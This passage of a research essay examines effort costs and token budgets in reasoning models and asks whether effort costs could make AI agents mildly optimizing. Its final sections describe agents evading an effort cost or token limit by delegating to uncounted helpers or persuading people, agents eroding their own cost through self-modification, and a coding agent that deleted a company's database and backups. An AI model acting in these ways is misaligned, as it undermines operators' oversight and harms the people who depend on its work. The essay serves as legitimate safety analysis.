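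Wang suggests giving models randomly chosen token budgets and measuring accuracy at each one. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, long failed traces could be bad luck under a sensible policy. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra tokens would be wasted. Some of the text does look wasteful, since failed traces contained more hedging on the visual puzzle and more repetition on the relational task than successful ones of the same length.

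### Rewarding reasoning for what it adds

Researchers have tried to teach models better habits by putting a price on tokens in training. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, by De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths, took its reward from the value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a piece of reasoning z is

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ log(length of z),

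where the probabilities are the model's own and γ is 0.1. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer. If 100 tokens of reasoning raise it from 20% to 80%, the benefit is 1.39, the cost is 0.46 and the reward is 0.93.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, doubling the length always adds 0.07, whether from 50 to 100 tokens or from 1,000 to 2,000. Each extra token therefore adds less than the one before.

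The researchers had the model write four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept the highest-reward one that led to the correct answer, and trained the model on these. They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own correct solutions regardless of length. Across three small models, the value-of-computation reward cut tokens by 20% to 27% relative to STaR. Accuracy was up to 1.5 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

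Reasoning shrank most on easy questions, defined as those that one of the small models could answer without reasoning. On these, Mistral 7B's reasoning averaged 32 tokens, compared with 98 after STaR. On hard questions it averaged 125, compared with 149. The model had therefore learned something about when reasoning helps, not just to write less in general.

However, it doesn't calculate that benefit when it answers a question. The formula requires the correct answer, which is available only during training, so γ applies only then, as does the penalty in a ponder cost.

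### Penalties for length

Most later methods reward the answer and its length separately. *LEAD* (2026) gives the general form as

reward = λ_c × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + λ_ℓ × (a score for brevity),

where the designer chooses both weights. Methods differ mainly in the score for brevity. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes some that penalise only correct answers for being long. ShorterBetter, according to *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026), treats the shortest correct answer as the ideal and penalises departures from it.

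L1, a reasoning model that Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, is trained to answer accurately while keeping its reasoning to a length the user specifies. The user can therefore control the length at run time, but has to decide how much thought each question deserves. AdaCtrl, from the same year, bases the length on the model's own estimate of the question's difficulty.

Huang and colleagues compared several trained versions of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 500 competition problems called MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME:

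| Further training | What it rewards | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 83.2% | 4,882 | 25.1% | 12,300 |
| GRPO | Correct answers | 83.6% | 3,907 | 28.3% | 8,767 |
| Efficient Reasoning | Correct answers, preferably short | 82.0% | 2,821 | 26.2% | 9,189 |
| ThinkPrune | Correct answers within a token limit | 81.7% | 2,826 | 23.7% | 7,085 |

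GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. With no reward for brevity, it cut tokens by 20% on MATH-500 and 29% on the AIME. Efficient Reasoning, which penalises length, cut them by more on MATH-500 but by less on the AIME. The training runs differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) argues more broadly that the training process itself and the maximum text length may account for some of the shortening that researchers attribute to length rewards.

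The size of the length penalty can also matter less than the formula suggests. GRPO usually scores an answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average for that question and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the penalty is proportional to length. The rewards differ only because of length, and the scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A penalty a tenth as large would give the same scores, because the differences and the standard deviation would shrink equally. Multiplying the reward for a correct answer by ten wouldn't change the scores either. On questions that the model always gets right, training therefore favors shorter answers just as strongly whatever the size of the penalty or the reward for correctness, at least until some answers start to be wrong.

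### Do models already have the information they need?

Huang and colleagues argue that models could stop at better times without learning anything new. The models they examined often kept reasoning after reaching the correct answer. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

To find better stopping points, they searched over several possible continuations, kept those with the highest average probability per token, and stopped when one reached the marker that closes the reasoning. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 92% right with this search and 84% with ordinary sampling, and the reasoning returned by the search was 29% shorter. When the closing marker appeared in these continuations, it was usually the model's most probable next token. When the search ranked continuations only by the probability of their latest token,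 reasoning became even shorter but accuracy fell to 79%.

The model's probabilities therefore contain the information, but it concerns whole lines of reasoning, and ordinary sampling chooses one token at a time. Extracting it also takes extra computation, because the search has to generate several continuations, and the 29% saving counts only the one it returns.

Training can transfer some of the search's benefit to ordinary use. GRPO compares eight answers to each question, and Huang and colleagues used a version of the search to generate two of them. The small model in the table then scored 84.8% on MATH-500 with 2,915 tokens and 28.8% on the AIME with 7,243. On Qwen3-8B, the method cut tokens on MATH-500 by 47% and raised accuracy slightly, from 94.4% to 95.0%. Rewarding correct answers was enough to shorten the reasoning, without penalizing tokens, because the search produced reasoning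 that was both shorter and more often correct. The model held information about whether more reasoning would help, which an agent needs whether or not thinking has a cost.

### Controllers that decide during a run

Another approach adds a separate controller and leaves the reasoning model unchanged. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read the reasoning as it develops. At the ends of paragraphs, this controller lets the reasoning continue, requests a more concise version, skips unnecessary steps or prompts the reasoning model to conclude.

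In training, a wrong answer gets a reward of −1. A correct answer gets 1 plus a bonus, which falls from 0.5 for the shortest correct answer to the same question to 0 for the longest. If these take 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets 1.25. The difference in reward between the shortest and longest is always 0.5, even if they are only 100 tokens apart, so the penalty per extra token varies from question to question.

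On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the controller raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut its token use by 47%. It also worked on models it hadn't trained with. Qwen3-14B improved from 71.0% to 74.1% with 54% fewer tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model used 46% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The token counts exclude the controller's own computation, but Wen and colleagues report that total response time also fell.

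The controller let reasoning continue more often on harder problems, 77% of the time at the highest difficulty level of MATH-500 and 66% at the lowest. This is sensible if extra tokens use few resources and hard problems are still solvable. The experiments don't show whether the controller stops early on problems that aren't worth solving.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, built a controller for AI agents, which take many actions in the course of a task. Before each action, it grants either a short or a long allowance of reasoning tokens from a shared budget. To train it, they ran the same task twice from the same point, once with each allowance, and recorded both the final result and the total processing. A tiny network learned to predict the differences. At run time, the controller grants the long allowance if

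Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H ≥ 0.

Q is the predicted gain in the quality of the final result from longer reasoning. G is the predicted saving in total processing, since more reasoning now can prevent repairs later. λ is 0.05. O and H measure pressure on the budget, and training sets their weights, p₁ and p₂.

O compares the extra tokens the long allowance would use with the tokens left in the budget. Suppose the short allowance is 128 tokens, the long one is 1,024, and 11 decisions remain, including this one. O is 0.20 when 4,096 tokens are left and 0.40 when 2,048 are left, so the long allowance needs a larger predicted benefit when the budget is smaller. H measures how far the remaining budget would fall short of giving every later decision the short allowance.

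In a test of agents' memory, Yan and colleagues got 81.3% of questions right with this controller, compared with 74.8% when they always granted the long allowance and 71.0% when they always granted the short one. On 126 programming problems, they solved 93 with the controller and 92 with the long allowance throughout, and the controller used half as many tokens. But in another memory test, always granting the long allowance was better, at 83.9% against 81.3% with the controller.

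The learned prices seemed to matter in the first memory test, where halving them lowered accuracy to 72.9% and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%. Those figures are rough because the test had only 155 questions and the researchers trained and selected the controller with 24 pairs of runs.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's judgement instead of a trained estimate. Its controller reviews what an agent has achieved, proposes further work, judges which proposal is worth its cost under the remaining budget, and assigns the work to other models. With GPT-5.5, it passed 71.5% of tests on a program-reconstruction benchmark, compared with 63.7% for a simpler controller with the same workers and number of model calls. The controllers also differed in how they stored and retrieved earlier work, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from weighing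 costs. The controller's own calls count against the budget, and this overhead could make results worse at small budgets.

### Would higher stakes lead to more thought?

Nearly all these methods treat every correct answer as equally valuable. A model trained this way can learn to think less about easy questions, because it gets the same reward for fewer tokens. But nothing in its training teaches it to think more about a question worth 15 points than about one worth a single point.

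*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to the exams by training a model to divide a hard limit across several problems. Fan and colleagues note that it still handles the problems in a fixed order. Designers could also state a different value for each training question and multiply the reward for a correct answer by that value. With the usual GRPO scoring, this would have no effect on questions that the model always gets right, so they would have to stop dividing by the spread of the rewards, as Wen and colleagues did.

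An explicit run-time formula could respond to stakes without further training. If a task's value doubles in Yan and colleagues' system, the predicted gain Q should count twice as much. The two budget penalties should too, because they represent harm to later steps of the same task. The value of saved processing stays the same, so doubling the other terms has the same effect on the decision as halving λ.

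Yan and colleagues varied λ, which sets the cost of processing, on MATH-500 without retraining the controller. They were testing sensitivity to that cost, but halving λ is also equivalent to doubling the value of a correct answer. When they halved it, the system made 712 requests to the model instead of 689, an increase of 3%. When they doubled it, the system made 655. The amount of computation therefore moved in the right direction, but the number of correct answers stayed between 474 and 476 out of 500, so the extra computation did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The controller also has no estimate of what a task is worth, so a person has to change λ.

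## Which AI mechanisms are learned cost signals and which are hard limits?

Every reasoning model has several hard limits that apply regardless of what it has learned about when to stop. The network's design fixes some of them, and a developer or user sets the others for each request.

Depth is the most basic of these limits. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers and GPT-OSS-20B has 24, and every token passes through all of them, whether it is easy or hard. Both models are also mixtures of experts, which means that each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. The larger model has 128 experts per layer. Its router selects which experts process each token, but the number is fixed at four.

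Depth limits what a model can compute before its next token, but the model can compute more before it answers by writing reasoning tokens. Each reasoning token takes another pass through all the layers, and later passes can build on what it contains.

The context window is the most text a model can take into account, including its own reasoning. For the GPT-OSS models it is 131,072 tokens. The smaller model used over 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, or about 15% of the window, so it would rarely reach the limit there, and a larger window would usually not improve its results.

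Longer tasks can fill the context window. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on the kind of data work that large companies do. The window filled up in 65 runs, all of them by Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. Higher effort settings fill the window sooner, and this model's average score fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high. The full window may explain part of that drop, although Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored slightly lower at high effort without ever filling its window.

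### A fixed share of tokens

Engineers can also limit how many tokens get full processing. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), tokens can skip some layers. At each of those layers, a router scores every token, and the layer processes only the k tokens with the highest scores, leaving the rest unchanged. The designer chooses k before training, so the total computation is the same for every text of a given length.

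In the best version, every other layer processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens (12.5%), and the rest skipped it. Part of a layer's work is comparing tokens with one another, and an eighth of the tokens require only a sixty-fourth as many comparisons. Some of these models predicted text as well as ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation and could generate it more than 50% faster.

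This limit implies a threshold score that a token has to beat to go through. Suppose k is 2 and four tokens score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. A token then needs more than 0.4. If the scores are instead 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, it needs more than 0.75, so a score of 0.7 is no longer enough. The threshold depends on which other tokens are competing for the same places, as it does when several items share a fixed amount of memory.

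When the model generates text, nothing enforces the limit on how many tokens go through a layer, because the router can't rank a token against later ones that don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict from the current token whether it would have been among the top k, and the predictions reached 99% accuracy. Each token goes through or skips the layer according to that prediction. The model now uses a learned rule in place of the hard limit from training, much as a model trained with a ponder cost uses a learned halting policy.

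Later systems vary in how strictly they fix total computation. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) applies the idea to looped models and compares two kinds of routing. One admits a fixed number of tokens to each loop, and the other assigns each token its own number of loops, so the total can vary. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture of experts in which some experts perform no computation. Without a constraint, the model used these experts too little, just as Graves's networks tended to ponder for as long as they could. The developers added a feedback controller that adjusts the router until average use meets a target. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average stayed within 1% of the target.

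A target for average computation isn't a hard limit, because any one text can exceed it. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficult tokens may arrive together, so a system that meets its average target can still be slow on some requests.

### Cutting reasoning off

Users can also set a maximum number of output tokens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this maximum covers both reasoning and the visible answer. A model that reaches it returns an incomplete response, sometimes before writing any of the answer, and the user still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic's *Effort* also calls its maximum a hard limit on thinking and response text combined.

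Budget forcing, a method from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), stops a model's reasoning but still gets an answer. When the reasoning passes a chosen length, the system inserts the marker that normally ends it, and the model moves on to its answer (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). In their exams, Fan and colleagues similarly cut off the reasoning when it reached the budget, then asked for the answers separately.

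Budget forcing can also make a model think for longer. When the model is about to stop, the system adds "Wait", and the model continues. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, which is only about two more questions out of 30. If the gain is real, the model had been stopping while further thought was still useful. A cost on further thought could explain this, but so could training on worked solutions of a certain length.

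### Settings that models learn to interpret

OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to support three levels of reasoning effort, which a user selects by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions at the start of the prompt. The phrase can influence what the model writes, but it can't cut the output off at a maximum length. Hu and Wang describe the setting as adjusting a length budget and interpret it as a ceiling, which doesn't fit well with how the setting works.

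Scores alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether a reasoning effort setting is a learned cost signal or a hard limit. Moving GPT-OSS-120B from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 56.3% to 95.8% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 85.9% to 90.0% on the broad MMLU exam. A hard limit on reasoning length could produce the same pattern, because it would reduce accuracy most on problems that need long reasoning.

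The model card doesn't explain how training rewarded different lengths at each level. It could have used a separate length penalty for each. In the first section's halving example with a reward of 10, penalties of 2, 1 and 0.5 per step would teach an agent to stop after two, three and four steps, and the settings "low", "medium" and "high" could each trigger one of these stopping rules. The user would in effect be choosing a penalty, but the model would need to learn only the three rules.

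Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their effort or thinking settings as guidance to the model. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, its model Claude still thinks about difficult problems, but less than at higher levels. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the system writes the effort level into the prompt, as with GPT-OSS. In OpenAI's documentation, effort "guides the model", which also uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any given level. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* says thinking levels control the maximum depth of thinking, but are relative guidelines that don't guarantee a number of tokens. Even the "minimal" level doesn't guarantee that the model won't think, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

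A token budget can be a soft limit. Google's *Thinking* describes the thinking budget for Google's older Gemini 2.5 models this way, and a model given a budget of 1,024 tokens may use more or fewer.

Adaptive thinking lets the model decide whether to think at all. Anthropic says that Claude bases this decision on how complex the request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. This describes an estimate of the benefit of thinking but doesn't mention a cost. Users who find that Claude thinks too often can add an instruction that thinking causes delay and is worth using only when it will meaningfully improve the answer. That instruction introduces a cost without specifying its size. Anthropic warns that the instruction's effect can depend on its exact wording, which wouldn't matter if the system calculated with a known cost.

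These documents describe only what users can expect from a setting, so it is unknown whether any of these models estimates a cost internally.

### The classification

The table covers the main mechanisms discussed so far. "Experience" includes training, because a system could learn a cost signal during training and then use it at run time.

| Mechanism | Where the price sits | Who sets it | Does the price change with experience? | Does use respond to reward at run time? | Closest human account |
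| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed depth | Hard limit | Designer | No | No | None |
| Context window or output maximum | Hard limit, with an implied price if it binds | Developer or user | No | No | Fixed total of visual memory |
| Budget forcing | Hard limit | User | No | No | An outside deadline |
| Mixture-of-Depths routing | Implied by a limit during training | Designer sets the share of tokens | In training, as the router's scores change | No | Fixed total shared between items |
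| LongCat-Flash's average target | Adjustment to the router | Feedback controller, to meet the designer's target | In training | No | None |
| Ponder cost | Training loss | Designer | No | No | A habit formed under past costs |
| PonderNet's KL prior | Training loss | Designer | No | No | Information account |
| Ouro's exit gate | Training target | Designer, while the operator sets a cut-off | No | No | A habit formed under past costs |
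| Halting by Q-learning | No price | Nobody | No | No | Learned value of control, without the cost |
| Length penalty on reasoning | Training reward | Designer, or a search for the price that meets a budget | In training, if there is a search | Largely untested | A habit formed under past costs |
| Effort setting or adaptive thinking | Not disclosed | Developer trains the model and user picks the level | Not disclosed | Largely untested | Following an instruction to try harder |
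| Token budget stated in the prompt | Implied by the limit, if the model treats tokens as scarce | User | No | Very little | Opportunity cost |
| Metareasoning program | Run-time calculation | Designer | Usually not | Yes | Expected value of control |
| PORA, Yan and colleagues' controller | Run-time calculation | Designer and training | In training | Only if a person changes λ | Opportunity cost |

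Several of these mechanisms are neither hard limits nor learned cost signals. A network trained with a ponder cost can keep computing for as long as its halting policy allows, so the penalty isn't a hard limit. The trained network also doesn't compare the cost of another step with its benefit, so the penalty isn't a learned cost signal. The network is like someone who learned to keep phone calls short when they were expensive and still does now that they are free.

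PonderNet's KL prior also acts only in training, but it sets a default stopping time instead of simply favouring fewer steps. It works like a weaker version of LongCat-Flash's target, which fixes the average across tokens but lets individual tokens differ. But Wu and colleagues found that a strong enough prior can make every token stop at almost the same point.

### When does a stated budget become a price?

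A limit can affect how a system divides its computation only if the system knows about it in advance. An agent that doesn't know it has six steps for two problems may use five on the first and have one left for the second. An agent that knows the limit can give each step an opportunity cost, because a fifth step on the first problem leaves one fewer for the second. To do this well, it also has to track how many steps it has used and estimate how useful the remaining ones will be.

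Developers can state a budget in the prompt, enforce it, or do both. In the exams that Fan and colleagues set, the prompt stated the budget and the system enforced it. Anthropic offers a task budget for long jobs but describes it as advisory, so the model is given a limit that may not stop it. With budget forcing, the system can enforce a limit that the model is not given.

The models in the exams didn't ration tokens sensibly even though they knew the budget. As the exams got longer, and tokens therefore scarcer, the link between difficulty and effort weakened. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models react to difficulty once they are working on a question rather than planning for it. The models behaved much the same way when predicting the output of short computer programs. On average, the order in which they worked correlated at 0.99 with the printed order, and their effort on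 a question correlated at only about 0.02 with its point value.

A stated budget is therefore a limit that could act as a price, but for these models it mostly didn't.

### Does any controller meet the definition?

A learned cost signal is an estimate of the cost of further computation that a system learns from experience and weighs against the benefits while it runs. Metareasoning programs weigh this cost at run time, but a person usually specifies it instead of the program learning it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model learns when stopping is worthwhile, but it doesn't learn a cost of continuing that would lead it to give up on a problem it might solve.

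PORA, the controller that gives an AI agent a short or long reasoning allowance, narrowly meets all three requirements. Its learned prices for pressure on the shared budget raise the predicted gain an agent needs to justify long reasoning when fewer tokens are left. These prices are a learned estimate of opportunity cost, which the controller weighs before every action.

The controller has two main limitations. First, the designer chose λ, which sets how much quality a saving in processing is worth, so the controller has learned how scarce tokens are within a task but not what processing is worth outside it. Second, the learned values of tokens stay fixed after training. If later tasks became harder near the end, saving tokens for that part would be more valuable, but the controller would still use the old values.

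People's effort costs may not be entirely learned either. In the Learned Value of Control model, a person can learn the value of time, but the intrinsic cost of control is given. A clearer difference from the AI systems is that this model keeps learning after every trial. *LACONIC* also keeps adjusting its penalty per token, but only during training. A controller that kept adjusting this penalty while in use, and weighed it against the expected benefit of more reasoning, would be a much clearer case of a learned cost signal, but no system in the table does both.

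### Could the cost be hidden in the policy?

The classification excludes networks trained with a penalty from the learned cost signals because they don't appear to use a cost at run time. A critic could reply that the cost is implicit. The first section's agent learned to stop after two, three and four steps for rewards of 5, 10 and 20. From any one of these choices, an observer could infer that a step costs the agent between 0.63 and 1.25. Psychologists infer human effort costs in much the same way. They have not found a figure of $1.02 in the brains of people who gave up that amount to avoid the 4-back, so it seems unfair to require an explicit cost inside a network.

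A network can have a cost signal without containing a number labelled "cost". But an implied cost isn't enough, because a hard limit can also imply one, and even a network with a fixed number of layers could then qualify. The network's behaviour also has to change in the right way when the reward or the cost changes.

With the usual GRPO scoring, the size of a length penalty doesn't affect training on questions that the model always gets right, so a policy trained only on those questions couldn't represent that size, even implicitly.

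The best available evidence on reward comes from the exams, where point values had little influence on effort overall. Fan and colleagues found that the three Qwen3 models were the most sensitive to point values, with correlations between effort and point value of 0.17 to 0.23 in the 20-question exams. For the two larger DeepSeek-V4 models, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.00.

These results count against the idea that reasoning models in general have a usable cost, but they are a weaker test of the objection, which is about models trained under a penalty. Two of the smaller models in the exams learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, which was rewarded for correct answers without a penalty for length. A model may also have a cost but fail to connect it to exam points, because its training treated every correct answer as equally valuable. That would explain the results, but it would also mean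 that the cost is tied to the rewards seen in training and can't be weighed against new ones.

A network could still learn a more general estimate, especially if its training varied both the value of an answer and the penalty per token and stated both in the prompt. Researchers could then raise the penalty on one kind of problem and test whether the model also thinks less about other kinds without being retrained on them. If it does, it should count as having a learned cost signal, even if nobody can find the estimate inside the network. An easier first step would be to run the same test on models already trained with a length penalty.

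## Would an effort cost make an AI agent settle for good enough?

An agent that weighs the cost of further thought usually stops before it finds the best possible answer. Some AI safety researchers also want agents to stop short, but their reason is that pursuing almost any goal to an extreme could do harm. Mild optimization is the proposal that an agent should achieve its goal well enough and then stop. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips. It might use every resource it can get to make sure it has made 1,000 and its sensors are working. They want a system that would "not try so hard", but point out that it isn't clear how to measure how hard a system is trying.

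Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses Disney's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can never be completely sure that its cameras and memory are working. Another bucket always makes a full cauldron slightly more likely, so it keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

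One remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that meets a threshold, such as a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. But flooding the workshop also meets that threshold. Taylor and colleagues note that a satisficer is mild only if it finds moderate plans before extreme ones.

An effort cost looks more promising because it gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 10, each bucket costs 1, and another bucket would raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. That bucket adds only 0.09 in expected value, so the broomstick stops. The online post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* derives a similar result for an agent that searches for plans. Examining a plan costs c, and the plan's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the best plan so far is worth u, examining one more adds (1 − u)²/2 on average, so the agent should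 stop once u is above 1 − √(2c). When c is 0.02, it accepts the first plan worth more than 0.8. It behaves like a satisficer, even though it is maximising the value of the plan minus the cost of the search.

### What happens when the stakes rise?

If a full cauldron is worth 1,000,000, the same extra bucket adds 9,000, so the broomstick pours it. How much more an agent does when the reward is larger depends on how fast its returns diminish. The table compares two agents for which each step has an effort cost of 1. One agent halves its remaining chance of failure with each step, as in the first section. The other succeeds with probability n/(n+1) after n steps, so its chances are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and step n adds the reward divided by n(n+1).

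| Reward | Steps if each one halves the chance of failure | Steps if the chance of success is n/(n+1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 999 |

When returns diminish quickly, multiplying the reward by ten adds only three or four steps. When they diminish slowly, multiplying it by a hundred leads to about ten times as many steps. Even the agent that takes 19 steps is hardly settling for good enough, since it has cut its chance of failure from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 500,000.

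Both curves can describe repeated attempts at a problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that on any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, as in the halving example. Averaged over many problems, it can fall much more slowly, because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures. If the success rate per attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the paper's formula gives an average chance of success of exactly n/(n+1) after n attempts. An agent that doesn't know how hard its problem is should therefore expect its chance of success to follow the slower curve.

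The figures in the table are for an agent that chooses the number of attempts in advance. If the agent can instead check each attempt and stop when it succeeds, it makes only about 14 attempts on average for a reward of 1,000,000. But on a problem where it keeps failing, it continues for almost a million attempts.

The slower curve also applies to tasks with no perfect answer, such as making a program run faster. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove a result implying that the best of n independent attempts beats one further attempt with probability n/(n+1). They also gave four AI agents, including Codex and Claude Code, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 such tasks. All four kept improving, but by the end they gained less from extra tokens than they would have from fresh attempts.

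On other tasks, an agent has less to gain by continuing. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), accuracy levelled off or fell after a point that depended on the model and the subject. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent that trained other models made about 90% of its progress on school mathematics problems in the first half of its token budget. The same effort cost may therefore restrain an agent on one task and have little effect on another. To predict which, the designer would need to know in advance how much is at stake and how much further effort would improve the result.

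### Effort that nobody counts

People often avoid mental effort by using tools, such as a shopping list instead of memory or a calculator instead of mental arithmetic. An AI agent can similarly pass work to tools or other agents. If the effort cost counts only the agent's own steps, the agent will do this even when it increases total computation.

In the halving example with a reward of 10, an agent that works alone for three steps gains 8.75 − 3 = 5.75. If it instead uses one step to instruct a helper that works for 20 uncounted steps, it gains almost 9. The agent does very little work itself, but the task receives far more effort than it needed. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a lazy person who creates a harder-working mind to do their work. A simpler form of uncounted effort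 occurred in Graves's networks when a penalty on expected steps failed to measure the steps they actually ran.

The best reply is to apply the effort cost to the whole system. If the helper's steps also cost 1 each, delegation yields at most 8.75 − 3 − 1 = 4.75, and the agent does better by working alone. *When Agents Slow Down* similarly counts tokens across the entire agent system. But an operator can apply the cost only to computation it can see. An agent with internet access might run a program on somebody else's computer, or persuade a person to do the work.

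*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* offers another reply, that even a penalty with a loophole makes an agent search less, and so makes it less likely to find the loophole. This may only delay the problem. An agent with a 1% chance of finding a way round the penalty at each decision has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 decisions. Delegation is also easy to find, since many agents routinely use tools and start other agents. An agent can get round a hard limit on its tokens in the same way if the limit doesn't cover the agents it starts.

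### Low effort and low impact

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, quoted in Farrant's (2026) *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, said the agent was doing a routine task and deleted the data to fix a problem with login credentials. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that a single request deleted the backups too and led to a 30-hour outage. The company later recovered the data.

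An effort cost wouldn't have prevented the database deletion, and might have made it more likely, because asking for permission or looking for a safer fix would have taken more steps. An effort cost penalizes the work a plan takes, regardless of how much the plan changes the world.

Taylor and colleagues treat impact as a separate research problem with its own difficulties. For example, a system assigned to build a house but penalized for every change it causes might build the house and then keep the owner out, because living there would change the owner's life.

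A defender of effort costs can reply that large-scale harm usually takes more planning than the task itself, so an effort cost would still discourage the worst plans. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides some support for this. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if it maximises a fixed and imperfect measure of good outcomes, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. In the paper's example, an agent that maintains software for an energy grid would need considerable skill even to get a code change accepted.

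That reassurance depends on what the agent has permission to do. The PocketOS agent needed only one request, because nobody had to approve it. The link between effort and harm also weakens as agents improve. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same online supplement, points out that a more capable agent can achieve more with the same effort. An effort cost that rules out a drastic plan today might not stop a later model that can find the plan in a few steps. Requiring approval for irreversible actions would address the danger more directly, whatever the agent's effort cost.

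### Can an agent unlearn its effort cost?

People may come to value effort that regularly brings reward, so an effort cost can shrink with experience. A learned cost signal is also supposed to change with experience. If the cost of computation falls, an accurate estimate of it falls too, and the agent thinks for longer. The signal is therefore useful for allocating computation but unreliable as a safety measure.

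*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that penalising an AI for doing more than a problem requires would be a "surface patch" that wouldn't last as the system became more capable and modified itself. Its main reason is that pushing towards a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. This is a judgement about how minds are likely to develop, and nobody has tested it on a system that can redesign itself. The supplement also predicts that companies won't try to build lazy agents, because such agents are less profitable.

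*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests the best reply, which is to make the cost part of what the agent wants. In the halving example, the agent stops after three steps and gains 5.75. If it removed its effort cost, it would take ten steps and, by its present standards, end up slightly worse off than if it had done nothing, so it has a good reason to keep the cost. A satisficer has no such reason, because a harder-working version of itself would also pass its threshold.

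This reply assumes that the agent judges changes to itself accurately. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) defines a less perfect agent, called an ε-optimizer, whose expected reward is always within ε of the best it could get. Suppose an agent similarly tolerates a loss of up to 0.5 on each problem. If it halves its effort cost from 1 to 0.5, it will take four steps instead of three. At the old cost, this is a loss of 0.375, which the agent can tolerate. At the new cost, another halving loses only 0.19, and each later halving loses half as much as the one before. The cost could fall almost to zero without the agent rejecting any single change. An agent that tolerates these changes may not seek them, but further training that rewarded only success could push it towards them.

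### A price, a limit or both

Human effort costs give some reason for optimism about mild agents. In the puzzle data that Wang analysed, people's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones, which may mean that some gave up when their prospects were poor. But people can also work extremely hard despite effort costs when enough is at stake. In one programming contest that Liu, Mang and colleagues studied, the top ten human contestants, who are hardly typical, kept improving for days and overtook AI agents that had levelled off.

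People's modest achievements may also be weak evidence of how easily they are satisfied. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* asks people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. Someone who says yes was held back by the difficulty of the task. People also have to sleep, and others can stop them, so their effort costs don't fully explain their restraint.

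A hard limit on steps doesn't depend on the stakes. Here are the two agents from the earlier table with a price of 1 per step, a limit of 20 free steps, or both:

| Returns | Reward | Price only | Limit only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure halves | 10 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Failure halves | 1,000,000 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Success is n/(n+1) | 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Success is n/(n+1) | 1,000,000 | 999 | 20 | 20 |

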